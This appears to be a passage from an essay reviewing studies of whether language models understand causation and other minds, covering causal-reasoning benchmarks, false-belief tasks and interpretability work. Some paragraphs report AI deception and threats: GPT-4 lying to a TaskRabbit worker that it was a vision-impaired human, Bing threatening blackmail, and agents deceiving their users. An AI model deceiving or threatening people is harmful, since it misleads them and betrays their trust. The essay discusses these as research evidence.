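People make systematic mistakes about causes too. Suppose a cellar floods if a pipe bursts or the roof leaks, and each happens half the time, independently. If the cellar is flooded and the roof is sound, the pipe must have burst. If the roof leaked, the flood is not evidence about the pipe, and the probability that the pipe burst is 50 per cent. Psychologists call this drop from 100 to 50 per cent *explaining away*.

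*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on problems with this structure. The students' estimates dropped by only about 10 points. They also tended to think one cause was more likely when the other was present, even though the instructions described the causes as independent. Most models explained away more strongly than the students did and treated the causes as independent. Replacing the names of the causes with random strings and adding irrelevant sentences made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, so it was probably not relying on familiar stories. An earlier study of 30 models, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), found that 24 explained away more strongly than people.

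The students may have been more sensible than this comparison suggests. If a river also floods the cellar half the time, a flood with a sound roof makes a burst pipe only 67 per cent likely, and the drop is 17 points instead of 50. The problems neither mentioned other causes nor ruled them out, and the students apparently allowed for some. Most models answered as if the stated causes were nearly the only ones. In this experiment, the models seem to have followed the causal rules in the prompt more strictly than people do, but that does not show that they understand causes better.

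People also see causes where there are none. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) reports that language models show this "illusion of causality" in judgements about health, and takes this as support for the view that they repeat causal language without understanding it. But the illusion can't by itself show that models lack causal understanding if it doesn't show that people do. It is more telling that different models responded very differently to the same evidence.

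*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) describes early findings that GPT models identified causal relations between events that had none. A simple possible explanation is that writers often say that one event led to another but rarely say that it didn't.

### Choosing which experiments to run

A model that has to choose its own experiments can't rely on a causal rule in the prompt. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a machine and four objects. Some of the objects, called "nexioms", could turn the machine on. On some machines any one nexiom was enough, and on others all of them were needed. Participants tried any combinations they liked and then had to identify the nexioms and the rule.

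If object A turns the machine on by itself, it must be a nexiom. But if A and B turn it on together, perhaps only A matters, or only B, or the machine needs both. Someone who then tries each alone and finds that neither works will know that it needs both. The numbers of participants and trials that got everything right were:

| | Any nexiom is enough | All nexioms are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
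| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally did worse than the "top" human participants on machines that needed every nexiom. But they defined the top participants as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and, when it succeeded, needed about as many tests (roughly 10, compared with 11).

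This result is hard to attribute to recall or wording, because the nexioms changed from trial to trial and the model could identify them only from its own tests. GPT-5's training data probably included psychology papers on similar experiments, which may have taught it how to proceed, much as an expert's records taught the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained.

The newest models have attempted much harder problems. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could repair simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had fallen. Each system had about 25 controls, and a model could run 15 experiments before recommending a fix. The controls had realistic names, but a program had assigned their causal roles at random, so background knowledge was little help. In some systems, a model that relied on correlations would have moved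 a control in the wrong direction.

A fix counted as working if it achieved at least 90 per cent of the improvement from the best available fix. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53 per cent of the systems, and in 43 per cent it also adequately explained the causes. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4 per cent.

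Most of the difficulty was in finding the right experiment. In one run, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control on its own in 94 per cent of the systems but tried a working fix in only half. Across all the models, agents that tried a working fix recommended it 95 per cent of the time. In a separate task, the models answered causal questions that specified which comparison to make. Nine of 17 models got at least 96 per cent of the simpler questions right, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which repaired almost none of the systems.

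*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts at one task. Across 3,779 attempts in a broader evaluation, 94.5 per cent of the errors came before the final inference. Agents usually reached the right conclusion once they had the right evidence.

GPT-6 Astra's repairs are impressive but do not require much causal insight. Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them in turn. It repaired 51 per cent of the systems. The script doesn't understand causes, but Chen and colleagues do, and they built in the step of testing a correlation before relying on it. GPT-6 Astra had to decide for itself which tests to run, so its success is better evidence of understanding than the script's. But we can't tell from the repairs alone whether it had a model of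 how each system worked or was searching by trial and error.

GPT-6 Astra repaired 61 per cent of the systems in which two controls work mainly in combination. Fifteen random experiments would rarely have found the right pair, because 25 controls form 300 possible pairs, even before choosing the settings. But these repairs are not a good test of Pearl's claim that predicting the effect of combined actions requires a causal model, because GPT-6 Astra could try a pair and see what happened instead of predicting the result. A better test would let a model try each control alone and then ask it to predict what the two would do together.

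The best models also do much better than the rest on other tests of discovery. *Unsatz* (2026) tests scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other model solved more than 24.

### Failure, partial success and the word "cannot"

A low score does little to support Tiehen's premise that language models cannot understand causal relations, because people who plainly understand causes can also get low scores. Samiei and colleagues found that when the machine needed every nexiom, 69 per cent of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects. Only 12 per cent succeeded among adults who planned tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead.

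However, human error doesn't excuse the models' lower scores on the counterfactual questions about passages, because people answered 91 per cent of those questions correctly. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" can also make a model fail a causal problem it had got right, which doesn't happen with people. This suggests that the model reached some of its right answers by an unreliable method.

A model may also have an ability that it does not always use. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) finds that models can recognise when a correlation doesn't justify a causal conclusion, but are less likely to hold back from drawing one when asked for practical advice. Similarly, a doctor may recommend a treatment to a patient who wants an answer, despite knowing that the study supporting it is weak.

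Some failures also seem to reflect a lack of practice. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained language models on simulated causal systems whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. The models then did better on medical questions they had not seen and on benchmarks built by other researchers. These gains are better evidence of a general skill than gains on more questions from the same generator, which could come from learning patterns specific to that generator. If training can improve causal reasoning, earlier failures do not show that language models are incapable of it.

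By contrast, a single clear success would refute the premise, and GPT-5's performance with the nexioms comes close to one. When three objects are on the machine and it turns on, one of them may be doing nothing. To identify the nexioms, GPT-5 had to distinguish the objects that made a difference from those that just happened to be there, which is causal understanding in the sense used here, though on a very small scale.

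A sceptic could reply that real understanding must be more general and more reliable. This standard is reasonable, but it makes causal understanding a matter of degree. To maintain that language models cannot understand causation, the sceptic would need to identify a kind of causal problem that they fail because they are language models.

The best candidates among these experiments are those on systems in which two independent faults each caused part of the loss, and those on systems in which a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of either kind of system. But Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly the right treatment for the subgroups in three systems of the second kind. It failed because it didn't repair another fault in those systems.

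## Tests of whether models use a causal model of other minds

A model that can work out which objects switch on a machine may still lack a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead people to act. Since the 1980s psychologists have tested whether children understand this, mostly with the *false-belief task*. In one version, a child hears a story in which Mia finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The child then has to say what Mia believes is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, and a child who reports what is actually in the bag will wrongly say popcorn.

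GPT-4 did well on such tasks soon after OpenAI released it in 2023. In one story that Tiehen quotes, Alice puts a photo in a shared Dropbox folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 answered that Alice would look in the original folder. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews the results of those years. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of his false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Winnie Street and colleagues tested it on questions with six layers of mental states ("I know that you believe that I want" has three), and it got 93 per cent right, compared with 82 per cent for adults. Tiehen admits that these results, taken at face value, would refute his argument.

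### Altered stories

In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a test that used a mislabelled bag of popcorn by making the bag transparent. The label should no longer mislead anyone who can see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were still opaque. This suggested that it had memorised the standard story. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a later study by Pi and colleagues that points to another explanation. Many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what transparency implies, which suggests that those errors came from misunderstanding transparency rather than beliefs.

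Models that write out their reasoning before answering do much better on altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new stories on Ullman's principles, because the models might have been trained on his. Claude got full marks on ten of them with reasoning switched on, but averaged 70 per cent on the same ten with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "Nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why.

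Two of the other four stories involved transparent containers, and in the other two an object was *on* something instead of in it. GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers, and no other model got any marks on any of the four. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes home. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Adu might well glance there first, but Claude's explanation treats the flower as hidden.

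de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard for models because people solve them by picturing the scene. They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers that were already within their reach, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

Some older results that they reproduce are more worrying. The test uses reworded versions of the story about Sally and her marble. In some versions the character ends up with a false belief about where the object is, and in others with a true one. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

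| | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.5 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
| o1 (high effort) | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 99.5 | 28.5 |

The bottom three are reasoning models. Someone who always answered "where she left it", regardless of what she had seen since, would score very well in the first column and badly in the second. o3-mini's scores look rather like that. Newer models may do better, but a high score on false-belief questions alone is poor evidence that a model keeps track of what a character knows.

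Even perfect scores on both kinds of question would not show how the model got its answers. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears that animals pass the "mirror test" if they notice a red dot on their own forehead in a mirror. He programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot passes, but it doesn't recognise itself. Its success doesn't show that the test is useless for animals, since they presumably don't work that way. Ullman made a similar point about false-belief tasks, and Tiehen relies on it.

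### Visible words and hidden states

Tiehen suggests how a model could pass these tests without a causal theory. People can't see one another's pains and beliefs, so a child who sees Joanna crying has to infer a hidden cause. A model is given the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", in which "pain" appears as plainly as "crying". It can learn which mental words go with which other words and use these regularities to answer questions about Joanna or Sally. Tiehen thinks children who could see pains as plainly as words on a page would never need a causal theory of mind.

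That last claim is doubtful, because people who can see a state don't have to infer that it exists, but they still have to work out what it does. In Murcia, everyone could see the droughts, the prayers and the rain, and they could still be wrong about what caused the rain. Similarly, a child who could see Joanna's pain would still need to know that treating the pain will stop the tears, but drying the tears won't treat the pain.

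Mental states are often hidden from readers of text too, because writers leave them out. "Joanna slammed the door and went upstairs without a word" doesn't mention anger, and the story about Sally can be told without the word "believes". A model would better predict what Joanna does next if it had some internal stand-in for her anger. Tiehen could reply that the model needs only an association between slammed doors and angry remarks.

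For ordinary stories, the two explanations lead us to expect the same answers. They differ in other cases:

- If a model relies on mental words, its answers may change with the wording even when the character's mind stays the same.
- What it has learned about one subject may not carry over to a story about another subject with the same structure.
- Its predictions of what people will do may not fit its explanations of what they have done, because it could have learned the two separately.
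- It may confuse the causes of a belief with signs of it.

People with open umbrellas usually think it is raining. If someone hands Pierre an open umbrella in a windowless room, he won't start to think it is raining. If someone tells him it is raining, he probably will think so, and may then take an umbrella. A model that knew only that umbrellas and thoughts of rain go together would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

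There is some evidence that wording affects models' answers. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used stories in which one character always knows where an item is. Olmo2 13b, a fairly small open model, still gave different answers about this character depending on what *another* character knew. Its answers also changed with non-factive verbs such as "thinks", which, unlike "knows", don't imply that the belief is true. This fits Tiehen's explanation well. The wording may have some of the same effect on people, though, because asking where someone *thinks* the marble is suggests that he may be wrong.

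*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) summarises a study of 41 open models, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). In that study, larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge, but the statistics of language did not fully explain the same sensitivity in people. We would expect this result if people have a causal theory of other minds and models have something less, but it doesn't show that every model has something less.

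Tiehen adds that a model with a theory of mind would use it to influence the people it talks to. Tests of strategic action examine whether models do this.

### Fruit and films

Muchovej and colleagues tested for three features that a causal theory of mind should have, whether or not it resembles the human one. It should be *coherent*, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be *abstract*, so that it applies whatever the story is about. And it should be *consistent*, so that the same theory both predicts and explains actions.

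The first set of stories is called ContainerWorld. Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket sits in the opposite corner of the room, about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt lists what the containers really hold, what Jason believes they hold and which fruit he likes, which is always at least one of the two. GPT-4o must predict which container he will open. There are nine possible pairs of contents, nine possible pairs of beliefs and three possible sets of tastes, which makes 243 stories.

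Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program based on how people reason. In the program, Jason walks to the basket only if it seems worth the trip. If he likes only apples, for example, he goes there only when he thinks the box holds nothing but oranges and the basket holds some apples. The real contents don't affect his choice, because he can't see them.

GPT-4o's answers matched this program's more closely than those of any of the simpler programs, which ignored Jason's beliefs, his desires or the effort of walking. Muchovej and colleagues took this as evidence of coherence. But the test is easy, because Jason has a reason to cross the room in only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes. Always answering "box" would match the program 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did correctly predict that Jason would go to the basket in some of the other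 four cases, which counts in its favour.

To test abstractness, they rewrote every story as one about a film festival, which they called MovieWorld. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. The films are action, romance or both, and the character may be wrong about which is which because he doesn't speak the local language. Waiting replaces walking as the cost. If GPT-4o used one theory for both worlds, its answers about fruit should closely match its answers about films. The correlations were:

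| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | .48 |
| What he believes | .78 |
| What he wants | .18 |
| What he believes and wants, together | .39 |

GPT-4o's answers about films also matched the program less closely. The second-best match was now a program that used what the character wanted but not what he believed.

The fruit and film worlds are not quite equivalent. If Jason likes apples and hates oranges, a box with both is as good as a box of apples, since he can take an apple. But someone who likes action and hates romance can't watch half of an action romance, so he might sensibly wait for the pure action film, while the program has him go straight in. This affects only a few of the combinations, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Since the comparison is with a program, it would also help to know how closely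 people's answers about fruit match their answers about films.

GPT-4o's result for beliefs was much better than its other results. Muchovej and colleagues allow that it may have had something like an abstract representation of belief. It apparently had nothing similar for desire, and a theory of mind that can't account for desires won't predict much of what people do.

Perhaps GPT-4o had a separate theory for each subject, much as Hurley's animals may have islands of rationality. Muchovej and colleagues tested this by asking whether its answers fitted together *within* each world. Suppose that Jason likes only apples and thinks there are apples in the basket. GPT-4o gives a 90 per cent chance that he will cross the room if he thinks the box holds oranges, and 10 per cent if he thinks it holds apples. Suppose also that the two beliefs are equally likely to begin with. If he does cross the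 room, the probability that he thinks the box holds oranges should be:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

When we tell GPT-4o that Jason crossed the room and ask what he believes, its answer should be close to this. These figures are invented, but Muchovej and colleagues did the same calculation with GPT-4o's real predictions and compared the results with its direct answers. In a more lenient test, they put the beliefs or desires that GPT-4o had inferred from an action back into the story and checked whether it would now predict that action. GPT-4o could pass this test with a strange theory of how minds work, as long as it applied the theory consistently.

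GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its explanations. This conclusion is too strong, because for the lenient test they report only that its score was not near-perfect. Still, the failure fits Tiehen's explanation better than it fits a single causal theory, which should work in both directions.

Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024, and read its answers from the probabilities it gave to the next word, so it had no chance to reason first. Claude did much better on the altered stories when it could reason, and a later model that wrote out what Jason wants and believes might also give more consistent answers. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o lacked a general theory of mind that it could apply without reasoning first, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.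 The researchers expected similar results from other models on the grounds that language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities, but whether they do is part of the dispute.

### How a model looks up a belief

Another way to find out how a model gets its answers is to look inside it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes each container holds, the model should answer "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the jar. It got 95.7 per cent of such questions right, and 99 per cent when the story stated who could see whom.

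The mechanism works rather like a cloakroom. The attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the owner the other half. To find the coat later, she only has to match the numbers. The model does something similar in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the drink.
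3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the end of the prompt. It matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. It uses that mark to find the word "coffee", which becomes the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call the matching in the third and fourth steps *lookbacks*. They tested this account with internal interventions, which alter a model's activity while it processes a prompt. They ran the model on a second story in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. Then they copied the model's activity at the end of that prompt into the same point in its run on the first story, one layer at a time.

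If the copied activity contained the word for the drink, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only a mark meaning "first drink", the model should say that Carla believes her cup contains beer, because the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer. Beer is the right answer to neither story, but the model almost always gave it when the activity was copied between layers 34 and 52. When the activity was copied after layer 56, the model answered "tea". So the model first identifies which drink it needs and only then retrieves the word. The mark takes up about 20 of the 8,192 dimensions of the model's activity.

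The model takes a further step when one character can watch another. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model marks that sentence and uses the mark to bring information about Carla's actions into its answer about Bob. Prakash and colleagues took a story stating that one character could not see the other's actions, and replaced the model's internal activity at that sentence with activity from a story in which he could. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. They could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves in this step, but they suspect it is the mark for the character being watched.

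Steele and colleagues similarly found that the model's answers depended on what characters saw. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. When the story stated what someone believed, adding a sentence about what they had seen made hardly any difference.

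### A theory of minds or a record of the story

These experiments show what causes the model's answers, but not that the model represents causes. Similar experiments could show what causes a bicycle lock to open, even though the lock doesn't represent causes.

The mechanism counts against the simplest version of Tiehen's explanation. The model's answer about Carla doesn't depend on how often words like "Carla" and "coffee" occur together, because changing a single mark makes the model answer "beer". It has recorded who did what and, when the story includes it, who saw what.

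Keeping such records is compatible with using a causal model, which needs records too. A structural causal model of Carla would have a variable for her belief about the cup and a rule that sets this variable according to what she has done and seen. The lookbacks come close to carrying out that rule. If we change what a character saw and leave the cup alone, the language model changes the belief it attributes to the character but not the contents it attributes to the cup. This covers the part of belief's causal role that concerns how beliefs arise.

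The rest of the role concerns what beliefs do, and evidence about that is missing. Prakash and colleagues asked what Carla believes, not what she will do. Steele and colleagues point out that their stories don't test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs. The lookbacks don't involve desires either. A model could record Carla's beliefs perfectly and still be unable to predict that she will reach for the cup if she wants coffee, or that she may ask Bob for beer if she wants beer.

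The records may not be specific to minds. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences that contrasted reality with another context, such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." The other contexts included dreams, films, the past, hypothetical situations and beliefs. They found a small part of a model's activity that controlled which colour it gave for one kind of context, such as a hypothetical situation, and then made the same intervention in the other contexts. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random intervention and 1 is complete control, the average effect was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models, and belief did not stand out from the other contexts.

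So these models seem to distinguish what Alice believes from what is true now in much the same way as they distinguish what a painting shows or what was true yesterday. As the example of Pierre's diary showed, making this distinction is not enough to have the concept of belief.

But the three models had only about 3 billion parameters, and the stories stated the beliefs outright. In their other paper, Steele and colleagues found that models of this size were unreliable at inferring a character's belief from what the character had seen, while models with 7 billion parameters did it well. Larger models may treat beliefs more distinctively. *Mechanist* (2026) also reports "belief heads", components that help models distinguish what someone else believes from general knowledge and personal belief. We would need to know that these heads do nothing similar for paintings to show that they are specific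 to minds.

Using the same mechanism to represent beliefs and paintings is not a serious failing in a model. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that beliefs, pictures, memories and hypothetical situations all rest on a single operation in human language, yet people still know that a false belief can lead someone to the wrong cupboard and that a false painting usually can't. A better test is whether the model then uses its record of a belief differently from its record of a painting.

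Researchers could test this directly by changing the model's internal record of what Carla believes and seeing whether its prediction of her behaviour changes too. They would also have to vary what she wants.

They could not assume that changing the record would change the prediction. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a rule under which blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. One intervention always changed the colour that the model reported but never changed its answer about who should get the object. Another reliably changed who got the object and had much less effect on the reported colour. The separation was less clean in a second model. If beliefs work the same way, a model might answer that Carla thinks the cup is empty and still predict that she will drink from it. This is one way a model could produce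 answers as inconsistent as GPT-4o's about Jason. If instead one change to the record altered the model's answers about what Carla believed, where she would reach and why, it would be hard to deny that the model had a causal theory of at least this small part of her mind.

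## Whether models act on what they represent about other minds

A model could keep an accurate record of what someone believes and never use it. Tiehen therefore proposes a second test, which is whether the model uses its understanding of minds widely. People use theirs in nearly all their dealings with one another, so a system with the same understanding should too. It should try to manipulate us or enlist our help by making threats, pleading, asking unprompted questions, or trading useful information for things it wants. He thinks it would be a waste if the system used such a powerful ability only when psychologists gave it false-belief tests.

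It would be unfair to test a chatbot's understanding of intuitive physics by what the chatbot does, because even one that understood why towers of blocks fall could not build one without arms. But a chatbot can change people's minds with words alone. Tiehen finds little sign that models do this to get what they want, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that they understand minds.

Two episodes from early 2023 look like counterexamples. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Tiehen replies that it did nothing to follow up the threat and had no clear purpose in making it. In the other, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to help with a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it was a person with a vision impairment. Tiehen thinks GPT-4 showed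 less agency than press reports suggested.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers' own account, partly supports him. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone, gave it a false name, and carried out its browser commands by hand. When it got stuck, they added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, writing in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The excuse was a good one because it explained why a human might need help with a picture. Still, GPT-4's training data included many examples of people making excuses, and one apt lie is weak evidence.

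Tiehen grants that if models regularly lied or threatened people to achieve their goals, this would be far more compelling evidence than any score on a false-belief task. Developers have since reported agents deceiving the people they work for, and he accepts that such research is relevant to his argument.

### What silence shows

Tiehen's test assumes that models have goals that manipulating people would serve. He can't take this for granted, because he takes no position on whether models have intentions. A system that wanted nothing would have no reason to plead with anyone, however well it understood minds.

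Training could also explain why a chatbot might not act on what it represents about other minds. Developers train chatbots to be honest and polite, and a chatbot usually writes only when a user has written to it first. A chatbot that never makes threats may still understand how they work, just as a diplomat may.

Unprompted questions are a fairer test, because a helpful assistant often has good reason to ask them. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), coding agents rarely ask for clarification when their instructions are vague, and instead produce confident but fragile work. This is some evidence for Tiehen's view. But an agent may fail to ask because it hasn't noticed that it is missing information, which would be a failure to understand its own knowledge rather than the user's.

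### A game of asking and telling

An experimenter can avoid these problems by giving the model a goal and letting it ask questions, share information or lie. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) does this with a text-based game. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as its opponents. The players see objects go into a bag, a box or a basket, but they miss whatever happens while they are out of the room. At the end, one player must name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point.

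Before that, the model can ask someone what a container holds or tell someone what it holds, either of which costs half a point. It can also pass, which is free. If B wrongly thinks the bag holds a ball, telling B the truth costs half a point and gains a whole one. If B is already right, it wastes half a point. The scenarios test four abilities:

- **Its own knowledge:** The model must answer, and should ask B if the contents may have changed after it left the room.
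- **Its teammate's knowledge:** B must answer, and the model should tell B the contents if B missed a change, but pass if B saw everything.
- **True and false beliefs:** B has left the room, and the model should tell B the contents only if B's belief is now false.
- **Teammate or opponent:** The model should share information with B but not with C or D, though it may lie to them.

Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024. Some models had to give a move immediately, and others could write their reasoning first. A player who chose the same move every time would score 50 per cent.

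The people did well on all four tasks. Ackerman reports that without written reasoning, models from before mid-2025 failed all four, while more recent ones matched people on the tasks about others but did not do much better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. With written reasoning, even older models did well on the tasks about others, and several recent ones also matched people on the task about themselves.

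The scores of individual models are less tidy. These are the percentages of correct moves without written reasoning for five of the models that had at least some success:

| | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True and false beliefs | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 48.0 |
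| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 78.0 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, did not fail at everything, but only GPT-5.2 could reliably distinguish a teammate with a true belief from one with a false belief. The others tended to tell their teammate, B, the answer whether or not B needed it. In one scenario, B watches C put an orange in the bag and then leaves, and nobody touches the bag again. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. When it could reason first, it noticed that B had seen the orange go in, and passed instead. Perhaps training models to be helpful makes them too ready to share what they know.

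In a further experiment, Ackerman asked six models what B believed was in the container when B was wrong, and they answered correctly 99.7 per cent of the time. In another, the prompt replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and the average score for true and false beliefs rose from 64 to 97 per cent. These results suggest that most of the models could work out a belief, and could act on a belief they had just read about, but could not reliably do both at once without writing anything down.

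There is also some evidence that the successful models were keeping track of beliefs. Adding events that didn't affect what anybody knew made little difference to their scores, but adding events that changed what the players knew or believed, for example by making B's belief false and then true again, lowered the scores.

The models' failure to recognise what they don't know is odder. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the model then leaves the room while the others stay. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed instead of asking a question, as if the apple must still be there. With reasoning, it noted that someone could have moved the apple, and asked B. Models may treat a story as if it mentions every change. The list version of the game included a reminder that things can happen while a player is outside, and the average score for self-knowledge rose from 53 to 92 per cent. Treating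 stories as complete may also help explain why agents ask so few questions.

The rules also allow lying. If C believes the truth and has to answer, a team that lies successfully gives up half a point and denies the other team a whole one. If C is already wrong, a lie gains nothing. Models that reasoned first were much better at lying in the first case and passing in the second. This resembles the tests on rats, in which the experimenter makes the food worthless and sees whether the rat stops pressing the lever. A model that stops lying when the listener is already mistaken gives better evidence of understanding than the TaskRabbit lie, because nobody varied what the TaskRabbit worker believed.

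Newer models generally played better, but the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that character training may be the reason. If so, models became more restrained as they got better at modelling others, and anyone applying Tiehen's test would mistake that restraint for a lack of understanding.

A model could still win this game without a full causal theory of mind. It could follow a rule such as "inform teammates whose information is out of date", without representing that telling B something changes B's belief, which changes B's answer. Ackerman searched about 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text and found almost none of the game's distinctive phrases, so the models probably hadn't memorised the game, but they may have learned the rule from other stories.

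### Knowing a belief and failing to use it

*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion using simulated conversations. The model read a character's memories and chose that character's next action from four options. In one conversation, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" If only the listener knows that the handle is broken, he should explain that the window won't open. If the listener thinks the handle works, he should try to open the window. If both know the handle is broken, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can still open.

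In Lombardi and Lenci's 200 simulations, which also included sarcasm and veiled threats, the model often chose an action that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. Stating what each character knew about the other's knowledge did not clearly help. Lombardi and Lenci call the model GPT-4, but in November 2024 they used GPT-4o mini, which is much smaller. In Ackerman's experiments, GPT-4o mini gave the right answer about B's false belief only 16 per cent of the time, and on three of the four tasks its moves were no better than chance even when it had a list of what everyone knew or believed. We can therefore learn little about larger models from Lombardi and Lenci's result. Some of their expected answers are also debatable, and they give no human scores on the same questions.

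*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports an even sharper split in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model might be asked whether a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk knows that it is sour, or whether she will pay for it or complain. Llama answered 99.4 per cent of the first kind of question correctly but only 28.9 per cent of the second, where guessing between the two options would have scored about 50 per cent. It seems to have predicted what people would do from the facts rather than from their beliefs.

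A reminder of the character's mental state raised the second score to 63.2 per cent. Llama could have worked out most of what the reminder said, so some of the original failure probably came from not using information it already had. But Saxena and colleagues caution that a better score with help does not prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. Worked examples had mixed effects, raising the score for predicting behaviour to 66 per cent but lowering the score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26 to 14 per cent.

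*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations of such gaps. The model may lack the ability, it may have it but not use it spontaneously, or its representations of beliefs may not be connected to whatever selects its actions. The book suggests that models use what they know about minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

If that is right, Tiehen is wrong to assume that a system with an understanding of minds would use it everywhere. He could reply that a record of a belief is not an understanding of belief unless it affects what the model expects people to do. This is a good reply for Llama without the reminder, but it is less convincing if a single sentence is enough to make the model use the record.

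### Bringing about a belief

A causal theory of mind should also help a model to produce beliefs in others. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this without any talking. A model had to give people in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving people and objects around. For example, to make Liam falsely believe that a clock is in the lobby, it could let him see the clock there, send him out and then move the clock. Some tasks required giving someone a belief about another person's belief.

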